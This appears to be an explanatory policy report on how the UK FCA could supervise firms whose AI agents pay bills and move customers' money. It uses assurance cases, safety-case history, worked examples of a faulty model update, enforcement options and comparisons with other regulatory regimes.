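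The firm starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. It adds evidence, such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. A good case also lists the known doubts. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. For example, "the agent passed 3,000 tests" is evidence, but it supports "the agent is safe for people with irregular pay" only if enough of the tests involved such people.

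The evidence a firm needs depends on the type of argument it makes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts arguments into types, one of which is comparative. If the example agent's firm claims that the agent pays fewer bills late than customers did before they signed up, it needs records of how often those customers used to pay late, as well as test results.

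A short case for the example agent might claim that the agent's main risks are under control for customers in its target market, as long as it moves no more than £250 at a time and £500 a week without their confirmation. Four narrower claims could support this overall claim. The evidence here is invented.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Known doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent almost never pays a fraudster | The payment system blocks payments to changed bank details until the customer confirms them, whatever the model decides | Testers tried 400 times to get around the block and failed every time | In a trial, 20% of customers confirmed a planted fraud |
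| It rarely leaves customers short of money for essentials | It can't take an account below £200 | 3,000 clean tests on simulated customers with irregular pay, so a harm rate below 1 in 1,000 | £200 may be too little in winter, and real customers are less predictable |
| No new model reaches customers untested | The supplier can't change the version until the firm accepts the new one | Version numbers in the log match the last three test reports | The supplier may switch versions in an emergency |
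| If the agent starts paying bills late, staff will know within a day | A program compares every payment date with the due date | Staff planted 50 late payments and the program flagged 48 | The program relies on due dates that the agent itself read |

The supervisor can learn most from the last column. For each doubt, she can ask who is working on it and when they expect to finish. She should also treat the overall claim as less certain than each of the four narrower claims that make it up. If each of those has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

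The FCA does not require firms to write an assurance case. It has chosen not to create a separate AI rule book, as WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) explains, and the Consumer Duty doesn't mention assurance cases. Firms must, however, keep orderly records that let the FCA monitor their compliance. The FCA also accepts that smaller firms may track only a few measures if they can show how they identify and address harm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA good and poor practice examples in relation to monitoring consumer outcomes* (2026). A supervisor therefore can't record a failing just because a firm has no assurance case. She can draft one herself from the firm's records and ask the firm for the information needed to fill any empty cells.

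AI developers have begun to write similar arguments about their most capable models. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report arguing that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low, and METR, an outside evaluator, reviewed the reasoning. Researchers have also written templates, including one for arguing that a model isn't capable of dangerous cyberattacks. Arguing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is of limited use for the example agent, because customers want it for its ability to move their money. Its firm has to base its argument mostly on limits, tests and monitoring, and revise it whenever the model changes.

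### The offshore regime after Piper Alpha

The UK's best-known safety-case regime followed the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed the North Sea oil platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that the owner or operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator. Regulations followed in 1992, and it is now an offence to operate an installation until HSE has accepted its safety case.

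Like the Consumer Duty, the regime sets goals. It requires the company that creates a risk to show that it can control that risk. Since 2005, companies have also had to get HSE's acceptance before making any significant change to an installation, and to review the whole case thoroughly every five years. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020), a review of the current rules, recommended keeping them.

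The evidence that the regime made platforms safer is encouraging but indirect. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) found evidence of a "substantial reduction in risk", but its figures came from a limited number of the safety cases themselves. Companies were also reacting to the disaster. In a survey of managers at 21 companies, nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. HSE expected the industry to have spent between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion on compliance by the end of 1995. Managers generally supported the idea of a safety case, but many found the process too bureaucratic, and one complained of writing separate cases for installations of identical design.

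The rule on significant changes would suit AI agents well, since a new model can change an agent as much as new equipment changes a platform. But HSE had to move only 320 installations to the current rules, over three years. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, and a single agent might get several new models a year. The FCA couldn't assess every update in advance, so in most cases the firm has to accept or reject the change, and the supervisor checks how the firm decided.

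### How the Nimrod safety case became paperwork

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had described it as safe. After a two-year investigation, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that writing the case became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise".

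*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes how the Ministry of Defence outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the base that flew the aircraft took part, and few people there knew the safety case existed. The people responsible signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks remained open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

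Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Many gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether the writers had followed the process but not whether their argument was right. He still considered safety cases invaluable. He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them to be called "risk cases", and agreed with two academics at York that a case should argue that the risks are controlled rather than that the system is safe.

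A bank could easily repeat these mistakes. It might pay a consultant for a 200-page document that lists forty risks alphabetically, and never show it to the staff who watch the agent at night. The supervisor can check for this in an afternoon. She can ask one of those staff what worries them most about the agent, and see whether the document covers it. She can trace one claim back to the original test records. She can also ask what the firm changed because of what it found while writing the case. If it changed nothing, the writers may have started from the conclusion.

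### Two firms and one faulty update

Suppose two firms each run a copy of the example agent and install the same model update on the same day. That week a credit card company redesigns its statements, and the updated model misreads the due dates. Each firm's agent pays 200 bills late each day, and each late payment costs the customer a £12 fee.

Firm A notices the problem and restores the old model after 2 days. By then the agent has paid 400 bills late, costing customers £4,800, and the firm refunds them all. Firm B learns of the problem from complaints after 49 days, by which time the agent has paid 9,800 bills late and customers have lost £117,600.

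Both firms had written the assurance case above, so both knew their programs for spotting late payments relied on the agent's own reading of due dates. Firm A had addressed this weakness by also counting the missed-payment notices that card companies email to customers, but Firm B had not addressed it. During the fault, both firms' programs reported that nearly every bill was on time.

| Question | Firm A | Firm B |
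|---|---|---|
| Could it have known that this harm might happen? | Yes. Late payment is an obvious risk for an agent that pays bills | Yes, for the same reason |
| Could it have found the fault by testing? | Probably not. It ran 3,000 tests on the update, but the new statements didn't exist yet | Probably not. It ran the same tests |
| Could it have noticed the fault in use? | Yes, and it did within 2 days | Yes. Its customers were getting the same notices, but nobody counted them |

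On these facts Firm A probably met the standard of a prudent firm. The supervisor could still ask why the firm gave the new model to all its customers at once. If it had started with a tenth of them, the agent would have paid about 20 bills late each day instead of 200. The problem would have been harder to notice, but even if staff had needed 4 days to spot it, only about 80 bills would have been late.

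The supervisor has a strong case that Firm B breached the Duty, mainly because of its monitoring. Each firm's customers lost £4,800 in the first 2 days, which Firm B couldn't reasonably have prevented. Firm B's customers lost another £112,800 over the next 47 days, which Firm A's monitoring method would have prevented. Even a slower method, such as reviewing complaints monthly, would have reduced the loss. In an example of good practice in the FCA's March 2026 guidance on rectifying harm, a firm that did this traced a one-day surge in complaints to a system change. If just 1% of the late payments led to a complaint, Firm B would have received about 60 in the first 30 days. Acting on them then would have saved customers £45,600.

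The judgement depends on details like the date of the redesign. If the new statements had been in use for a month before the update, both firms could have tested the new model on recent bills. The fault affected about 0.3% of the agent's actions, so a random sample of 1,000 recent actions would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty action. Firm A's testing would then look much weaker, although its customers would have lost the same amount.

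### If Firm A was only lucky

Now suppose the supervisor compares the dates in Firm A's records and finds that the firm never ran the 3,000 tests on the update. An engineer was on holiday, and the firm installed the new model anyway. Everything else is the same as before, including the refunds.

The missing tests wouldn't have found the fault, so their absence didn't cause the late payments. But Firm A released the new model without knowing what was wrong with it. If the model had instead sent 200 rent payments of £900 to fraudsters each day, customers would have lost £360,000 in the same 2 days, and the firm might have recovered little of it. Firm A relied on its monitoring alone, and the fault happened to be one that monitoring could catch while losses were small.

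The supervisor should therefore treat the skipped test as a failing in its own right. She would struggle to show that skipping it caused foreseeable harm, but she has other rules to rely on. The law firm Hogan Lovells expected the FCA to keep using Principle 3, which requires firms to organise and control their affairs responsibly, against firms whose systems are too weak to deliver the Duty. Firm A's quick response and full refunds don't show that it tested the update, but they still count in its favour when she chooses what to do.

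### Why harm and its absence both mislead

A supervisor can wrongly treat harm to customers as proof that a firm broke the rules, or the absence of harm as proof that it followed them.

Suppose 100 firms run agents, and each installs four model updates a year. One update in ten has a serious fault. Of these firms, 95 test updates before release and catch nine in ten of the serious faults. The other 5 don't test. Over a year, a serious fault would reach customers at about four of the firms that test and two of the firms that don't.

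About two-thirds of the firms whose customers were harmed would have tested properly, and about three of the five careless firms would finish the year with no faults. Harm is still useful evidence, because a careless firm is nearly nine times as likely as a careful one to let a serious fault through. The supervisor therefore has good reason to investigate first where harm has occurred, but still needs to examine what the firm did.

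A clean record becomes more misleading the longer it lasts, because people stop checking. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, gave the Nimrod's 30 years of safe flying as an example of an untested assumption. A firm whose agent has run for a year without complaints may see little reason to keep paying for tests. The supervisor should ask this firm for the same evidence as one that has just had an incident, though perhaps less often.

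Hindsight causes the opposite mistake, because the fault seems obvious once she knows that the card company redesigned its statements. The FCA has promised not to judge firms with hindsight, including on products they no longer sell, according to Mortgage Solutions' *FCA will not judge firms on 'benefit of hindsight'* (2024). In March 2026 the FCA began consulting on reforms with the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles individual complaints. Under the proposals, the ombudsman would apply only the standards in force when the firm acted, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View* (2026).

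Hindsight is hard to ignore, even for a supervisor who has promised to. The supervisor can guard against it by giving the firm's records from before the update to a colleague who doesn't know what happened next. If the colleague thinks the testing plan was reasonable, the supervisor should hesitate to call it careless. The same method works for a firm with a clean record, because the colleague may find that the firm had no testing plan.

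### Choosing a response

The FCA calls its firmer supervision "assertive", and its options range from a conversation to formal requirements. It intervened 382 times in the last financial year, according to its July 2026 newsletter, *Enforcement Watch 2*. The supervisor should use the least forceful response that will stop the harm and put it right, and move to a stronger one if the firm doesn't cooperate or the facts turn out to be worse than they first appeared.

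An **information request** is the natural first step when she doesn't yet know what happened. For Firm A, she needs the dated test report, the alert staff received and the time they restored the old model. She could tell from these records whether Firm A was careful or lucky. For Firm B, she should also ask when the first complaint arrived and who read it.

The supervisor can order a **skilled-person review** when she can't settle a question from the firm's own records or doesn't trust them. The FCA sets the scope of the expert's work, and the firm pays for it. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* lists 31 reviews, only one under technology and information management. Reviews that finished that year cost £2.5 million on average, about 21 times what Firm B's customers lost. A narrow review might cost much less, but for Firm B a review makes sense mainly if the supervisor suspects that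 its monitoring is also failing in other ways. The firm appointed the expert in 26 of the 31 cases, so the supervisor should check that the expert has tested AI agents before and didn't help to build this one.

**Restriction on the firm.** If harm is continuing, or could easily start again, the FCA can invite the firm to accept a requirement voluntarily or impose one. One fund manager couldn't show that it was delivering fair value or actively monitoring customers' outcomes. It agreed to take no new investors and no more fees from its existing funds, and later went into liquidation. The FCA could ask Firm B to take no new customers for its agent and install no new models until it can detect late payments independently. Unlike a shutdown, this would keep existing customers' bills paid. If Firm B had already fixed its monitoring and proved it with planted cases, a restriction might add little.

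The FCA's **product intervention** power lets it make rules for a whole type of product, which suits a problem that many firms share. The FCA's *PROD 2 Statement of policy* says such rules can require or remove particular features, restrict sales or, in more serious cases, ban them. The FCA is more likely to use them where a product has many customers, could cause each of them large losses, or affects vulnerable groups. In an urgent case it can skip public consultation, but the rule then lasts for at most 12 months, and the FCA can't make substantially the same temporary rule for another 12 months after that. Intervention might be justified if several banks' agents sent rent to fraudsters after reading forged emails, but not for late card payments at two firms.

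The FCA can press a firm to compensate its customers alongside any other response. After reviewing how insurers valued vehicles, it expected about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million, roughly £740 each. The sums at Firm B are much smaller, so the supervisor should check that the firm doesn't treat them as too small to repay. In its guidance on rectifying harm, the FCA criticises a firm that excluded payments under £250 without considering who would lose out. The same threshold at Firm B would deny a refund to anyone who had paid fewer than 21 late fees.

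Under the guidance, a firm should also include everyone affected since the fault began, even if they have left or never complained. Firm B knows which bills were late and can pay the money straight into customers' accounts, so it has no reason to make them apply. It should also ask the card company to correct any late-payment marks on their credit records, since these could cost a customer far more than £12. Firm A was right to refund its customers even though its fault was brief, because each of them lost a definite sum. The guidance gives an example of an insurer that reasonably chose not to run a redress exercise after a one-day pricing error, but that error had almost no effect on what customers paid.

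The FCA opens an investigation when its supervisors find serious misconduct and it thinks an investigation is necessary, proportionate and likely to deter other firms. It considers potential harm as well as actual harm, so it can still investigate a firm that, like Firm A, caused little harm only by luck. If Firm A had skipped one test, a formal requirement to test future updates would probably be enough. If it had skipped every test for two years and told the FCA it had run them, an investigation would be more appropriate, even if customers had lost only £4,800.

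Much depends on what Firm B's managers knew. If complaints sat unread in an inbox for six weeks, its monitoring was poor. If a manager read them on day 10 and kept the agent running to avoid missing a sales target, the firm probably also acted in bad faith, because the FCA's guidance uses that term for firms that keep selling a product they know is causing harm. Stopping the fault wouldn't necessarily end the matter. The FCA lifted a voluntary requirement on Consultation Claims Limited, a claims management company, after it complied, but still opened an investigation into its earlier conduct.

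### Enforcement so far

By July 2026 the FCA had 11 open investigations into possible breaches of the Consumer Duty, the first opened in August 2024. It described none of them as a case about AI. They cover matters such as high fees, misleading promotions and poor handling of insurance claims. Two investigations come closest to the example agent, both into insurance firms whose operational failures delayed complaints and left customers unable to see their account information. An investigation into a small financial adviser is also relevant because it concerns whether the firm carried out or documented its assessments of fair value. A firm with an agent could face the same question about its tests if it can't show that it ran them.

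Few firms let AI agents move customers' money yet, and investigations take years, so the lack of an AI case doesn't show that firms are using AI well. Law360 reported that lawyers have warned of a crackdown on the AI failings the FCA detected at more than 200 firms. Any AI case would probably rest on existing duties. A July 2025 briefing published on Regulation Tomorrow suggested that a firm could breach the FCA's principles if it didn't understand how its AI made decisions or didn't monitor the results, particularly where customers might be harmed.

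An American case shows how regulators could enforce outcome duties on automated decisions. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its automated lending decisions. The state relied on existing consumer protection and fair lending laws and alleged, among other things, that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects on different groups of applicants.

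## When a specific control should be prescribed

Firm B's agent paid thousands of bills late before the FCA had a strong case against the firm. If a rule had required every such firm to check due dates against a source other than its agent, an inspector could have found the weakness before launch. But few rule-makers would have thought of that check in advance, and it would not protect against forged emails. The FCA has to decide which safeguards, if any, it understands well enough to require from every firm.

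### Outcome, process or control

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. An outcome duty targets the result, and a strict one might allow at most one payment in 100,000 to go to the wrong person. A prescribed control targets the action, for example by making the firm block any payment above £1,000 until the customer confirms it. A required management process targets the planning, so the firm has to identify what could go wrong, choose its own safeguards, check that they work and correct them when they don't.

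American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to find each point where they could control contamination, set their own limit for it, monitor it and keep records. Inspectors can read the records and take samples. Massachusetts required less of heavy users of toxic chemicals, who had to write plans for reducing their use but didn't have to follow them. A rule that made firms write a test plan for an agent would have the same gap unless it also made them run the tests.

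The Consumer Duty combines an outcome duty with a management process and prescribes few controls.

Coglianese and Lazer choose between the three approaches based on how much it costs the regulator to measure the outcome and how similar the firms are, both at one time and as technology changes. Whether the regulator knows what works depends largely on how similar the firms are, because a good method is easier to find when they all do the same thing.

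| | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | Firms differ or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome is cheap to measure** | An outcome duty or a prescribed control could work | Outcome duty |
| **Outcome is costly to measure** | Prescribed control | Management process |

An agent product as a whole belongs mostly in the bottom right. Firms use agents for different tasks, suppliers replace the models every few months, and counting the customers who spent a weekend without heating would be expensive. This supports the FCA's reluctance to write detailed rules. But a supervisor can apply the criteria to one part of the product at a time. For example, nearly every payment system can reject a payment above a set amount, even though the models differ and change.

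### How principles-based regulation can fail

The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), was a leading advocate of regulating through broad principles, which can cover conduct that specific rules miss. In one case, five traders at Citigroup in London built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. They broke no specific rule, because no rule-maker had imagined the strategy. But the FSA fined the bank £4 million and made it give up its £9.96 million profit for breaching two principles, one on care and diligence and the other on responsible organisation.

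Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, used this case to show the main advantage of principles, but she also explained how they can fail. *Forms and paradoxes of principles-based regulation* (Black, 2008) identifies seven paradoxes, several of which matter for AI agents.

A principle can acquire a precise meaning that isn't written in the rules. London's junior stock market had no rule on how many shares a company must offer to the public, but the exchange expected at least 10%, which insiders knew and a newcomer might not. If FCA supervisors came to expect a 24-hour delay on payments to new payees, a small firm could likewise learn of that expectation only when it failed to meet it.

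Firms may also give up the flexibility that a principle offers. *The 'Principles' Paradox* (2008) explains that people who face unpredictable liability tend to follow the most cautious reading of a principle, as if it were a strict rule. Black added that consultants sell similar compliance systems to many firms, so the firms' practices converge. If ten banks have the same £500 cap, they might have copied it from one adviser, so the supervisor would learn little from their agreement.

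Firms stop taking a principle seriously if the regulator never punishes breaches, but they demand detailed rules for protection if it punishes every small misjudgement. Detailed rules also help compliance staff to say no. A head of product will debate a compliance officer's claim that an agent "may cause foreseeable harm", but usually stops arguing when told that the law requires a stop function. The judgements that principles require may overwhelm weak compliance departments.

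The 2008 financial crisis badly damaged the reputation of this approach. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, described how the FSA had relied on banks' managers and on tidy reporting lines. The FSA believed it was monitoring Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that collapsed, on a "close and continuous" basis, but contact was remote and occasional. The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said afterwards that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA renamed its approach "outcomes-focused", increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began testing what firms' systems delivered, but it kept its 11 principles. The crisis is therefore better evidence against trusting firms without checking than against broad duties.

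The FSA's retail supervision was more demanding, even before the crisis. When firms offered customer satisfaction surveys as evidence that they had sold suitable products, the FSA replied that customers can be satisfied with an unsuitable product if they can't judge it. Regulators should give the same answer to a firm that offers high ratings as evidence for its agent.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

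On 1 January 1993 New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a code that set out how buildings had to perform. Builders could use "alternative solutions" if they could show that these met the code. The government wanted more innovation and lower costs, and had spent about a decade preparing the change.

A Mediterranean style of house then became popular, with flat plaster-like walls, no eaves and enclosed balconies. Many of these houses had no drainage gap behind the cladding, so wind-driven rain that got in through cracks and joints couldn't get out. From 1995, many also had untreated timber frames. The official inquiry's *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) found that large parts of some frames had rotted within two years. In many other houses, the damage stayed hidden inside the walls for much longer. Owners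 who discovered it had reason to keep quiet to protect their homes' value, and many legal settlements were confidential, so other builders didn't learn from these cases.

In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that repairing New Zealand's leaky homes would cost NZ$11.3 billion, based on 42,000 affected homes within a possible range of 22,000 to 89,000. Layton, in *Regulating the Building Industry*, explained why this figure overstates the cost of changing the rules. Adjusting for changes in construction prices between 1991 and 2008 reduces it to about NZ$5.6 billion. Some houses would also have leaked under the old rules, and the new code had benefits. Layton thought it conceivable that the change did more good than harm.

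The crisis had other causes besides performance standards. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) questioned the common view that it shows performance-based law failing. Evidence from Vancouver gives this doubt some support, since more than half of 800 apartment complexes built there between 1980 and 1995 leaked, well before Canada adopted an objective-based national code in 2005. Mosley, a former local government manager, pointed to political pressure to cut building costs. Responsibility was also unclear. A large site could have over 50 subcontractors, and a later government review found that designers thought the builder had to meet the code, while builders thought the council did.

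The code still made the problem worse in one respect. Hunn and colleagues found that the official documents on how to meet it gave too little detail about keeping water out, compared with subjects such as structural strength. They recommended adding more prescriptive solutions within the performance-based system. Builders told them that a second line of defence, such as a way for trapped water to escape, would add little to the cost of a house. Large housebuilders that used tried and tested designs had mostly avoided the leaks.

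In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the outcome was costly to measure, because inspectors might have had to cut into walls. But although the houses varied, a basic method for draining water was cheap and well known. The regulator could have required drainage and left the rest of the design open.

The institutions around the building code were too weak to correct its mistakes. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes this to weak feedback from local authorities and unclear responsibility for spotting failures. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* argues that returning to the old system would not have solved the problem, and recommends new institutions to collect knowledge and decide on technologies whose performance nobody can fully measure before use. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, May (2007) found similar accountability gaps in food, fire and nuclear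 safety, and warned that they could allow subtle forms of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

An agent could cause the same kind of slow, hidden damage. Suppose it keeps each customer's £5,000 in an account that pays half a percentage point less than a similar account elsewhere. Each customer loses £25 a year and probably never notices, but 100,000 customers together lose £2.5 million a year. Regulators could require firms to compare the interest customers earned with a simple benchmark once a year. This would be cheap, and it would reveal the loss without telling firms which accounts to use.

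### Algorithmic trading

Trading programs can cause harm too fast for anyone to correct it. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. The day's orders reactivated an old function on the eighth, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

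The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which made the problem worse. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares built up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order.

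Knight's loss is a strong argument for automatic limits. A duty to avoid harm, enforced months later, couldn't have recovered the money. Knight also already had a strong incentive to protect itself, since the money was its own and the loss nearly destroyed it. But the SEC had required brokers to have such controls since 2011, and it fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule. Prescribing a control does little unless somebody checks that firms have installed it and that it works.

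The UK rules on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, came from EU law. They require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. Firms must also have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders, and alerts that go out within five seconds of the event that triggers them. The rules mostly let each firm decide the size of its limits, so a small firm trading government bonds and a large one trading shares can use the same types of control with different limits.

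The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many applied them on an internal server, so orders that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm.

The results were less consistent where the rules call for more judgement. Some firms had unsophisticated simulation tests or considered too few market conditions, and some tested without a written policy. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some didn't understand how the vendor had developed them. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the technology to challenge the traders. In the best firms, managers checked whether staff had wrongly classed an important software change as minor.

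According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA asked two firms for attestations, which are formal confirmations that they have made or will make improvements.

The most specific requirements were the ones every firm met, which suggests that prescribing a control gets it installed. But ten firms are a small sample, and the FCA checked whether controls were adequate without measuring how much harm they prevented. These firms also lose their own money if a limit fails, whereas a bank's customer may bear the loss if the bank's agent sends their rent to a fraudster. Banks therefore have less reason to install limits voluntarily, which strengthens the case for requiring them.

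Coglianese and Lazer's criteria leave out when the regulator can measure the outcome, which mattered in both the New Zealand and Knight cases. Rot in a wall becomes visible years too late, while a trading loss is visible at once but grows too quickly for the regulator to step in. A control is worth prescribing for either kind of harm if it is cheap and known to work.

### The case for each position

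The FCA has argued that its existing rulebook is flexible enough for AI, according to Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*. Mortgage Solutions' *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks* (2025) reported that the FCA took the same view of mortgages and that any guidance would be principle-based and outcome-focused. The Citigroup case is the best argument for this view. An agent will eventually cause harm in a way that no rule prohibits, and the regulator will need a broad duty to act on. A detailed rule written for today's agents could also make firms keep an outdated safeguard when a better one is available.

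Much of the industry agrees. Matthew Connell of the PFS, a professional body for financial advisers, argued that good governance and processes can address the risks without AI-specific regulation. Other firms and trade bodies want clarity, as long as examples don't become rules in practice. The FSA promised that industry guidance it had approved would protect firms that followed it and would never be used against firms that didn't, but Black warned that firms can still treat guidance as detailed rules. A bank's lawyers will usually advise copying an FCA example even if the bank has a better idea, because the example is easier to defend.

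But this is also an argument for writing a few formal rules. If firms are going to treat a published example as compulsory anyway, the FCA might as well consult on it, estimate its cost and state its limits, none of which happens when a rule is unofficial.

The consumer group Which? emphasises the power to intervene promptly. A flexible duty protects customers only if the regulator acts on it quickly, because an agent could keep paying the wrong people throughout a two-year investigation. The FCA can already make temporary product rules without consulting first, so it may need new powers less than it needs better information and more willingness to act. Even a prompt regulator would take days, so the firm also needs its own way to stop the agent within minutes.

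The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (20 January 2026) criticised the regulators for a "wait and see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. The Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the regulators, called for guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, rather than a new rulebook. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, it also wanted the FCA to explain accountability and the level of assurance expected from senior managers. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) describes this as explaining how much managers need to understand the systems they oversee. The Committee also recommended AI-specific stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks caused by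 automated systems.

The Committee's best argument is that uncertainty itself does harm. A cautious firm may keep a useful agent off the market because it can't tell what the FCA would accept, while a reckless one launches and argues about the principle later. Clear guidance would help the cautious firm and make it harder for the reckless one to plead ignorance.

### Whether the FCA answered the Committee

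The Committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA then published its collection of good and poor practice in October and its approach to agents in November, both before the Committee's deadline.

These publications meet much of the request on consumer protection. Firms now have examples on the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, a list of activities for which an agent may need authorisation, and a warning that agents need clear limits. They still have to work out how far an example applies to a different product, which is unavoidable under an outcome duty but leaves the guidance less "comprehensive" than the Committee wanted.

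The answer on senior managers is weaker. The FCA has repeated that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers even when the firm buys the system from a supplier. But an executive also needs to know how much checking is enough, such as whether she could rely on a supplier's test report if her own team had repeated a tenth of the tests, and whether she needs to understand why the model makes mistakes or only how often. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard noted that it can be hard even to identify the responsible manager.

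The FCA could publish two or three worked cases without setting a universal pass mark. Each would set out the evidence a manager had when she approved an agent and whether the FCA thinks she took reasonable steps. One case should involve a manager who took reasonable steps even though customers were harmed. Otherwise, managers may assume that any harm will count against them and follow the most cautious reading of the rules.

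### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore relies mainly on management processes. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates its financial firms, began consulting on *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* in November 2025. In the draft, which covers AI agents, MAS asks firms to make their boards and senior managers responsible for AI risk, keep an inventory of AI systems, assess how much each could matter, and apply controls from development to retirement in proportion to that assessment. Breaching MAS guidelines carries no penalty in itself, but a firm that ignores them can expect MAS to judge it riskier.

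A separate Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, covers all industries and is more specific about controls. It advises limiting an agent's tools and permissions, choosing the points where a person must approve an action, rolling agents out gradually and monitoring them. It also warns that people may approve requests too readily.

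The EU AI Act is binding law and prescribes more. Systems for uses it classes as high-risk must record events automatically, and their human overseers must be able to interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. In finance, the high-risk uses are mainly assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for these uses, so a firm has to check which date applies to it.

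| | MAS guidelines | IMDA framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Supervisory guidance, issued for consultation in November 2025 | Voluntary, launched in January 2026 | Binding, with duties starting in stages |
| **Main method** | Management process | Management process, with suggested controls | Management process and prescribed controls for high-risk uses |
| **Effect on the example agent** | The firm assesses the agent's risk and chooses controls to match | The firm is advised to limit permissions and choose approval points | A disclosure duty, but probably not the high-risk duties |

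The last cell shows a weakness in sorting products by use. The example agent moves savings and pays bills but doesn't decide who gets a loan, so the Act probably wouldn't require logs or a means of stopping it, even though it can send £900 to a fraudster. The Act would require both for a model that only scores loan applications. Other EU laws still cover payments by the agent. But a legislator who wanted to control agents would do better to start from what a system can do without approval than from the subject of its decisions.

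Singapore's approach avoids this problem because the firm has to assess each system. But the approach depends more on the firm being honest and competent, and on MAS checking the assessments. MAS supervises a small and concentrated financial sector, while the FCA is responsible for tens of thousands of firms and can't discuss every assessment, so the FCA has more reason to prescribe a few controls it can check quickly.

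### Four candidate controls for agents

The criteria give different answers for logs, stop functions, caps and disclosure.

| Control | Could the FCA judge the result without it? | Would one rule suit most firms? | What to prescribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Rarely | Yes | The log, its minimum contents and how long to keep it |
| Stop function | Yes, but often too late | Yes, for the ability to stop; no, for what happens next | The function, a maximum time and regular tests |
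| Transaction cap | Yes, but often too late | Yes, for having a cap; no, for its size | A cap outside the model, at a level the firm sets and explains |
| Disclosure of an agent | Mostly | Yes, where a person could be misled | A short notice, with no credit for preventing other harms |

The case for prescribing a control is strongest for **action logs**. Without a log, nobody can count wrong payments or identify which model made them, so an outcome duty is hard to enforce. Every firm can keep one, whatever model it uses. Keeping a log would also be cheap. If each entry takes 20 kilobytes, the example agent's 2 million monthly actions need 40 gigabytes, and six years of them would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

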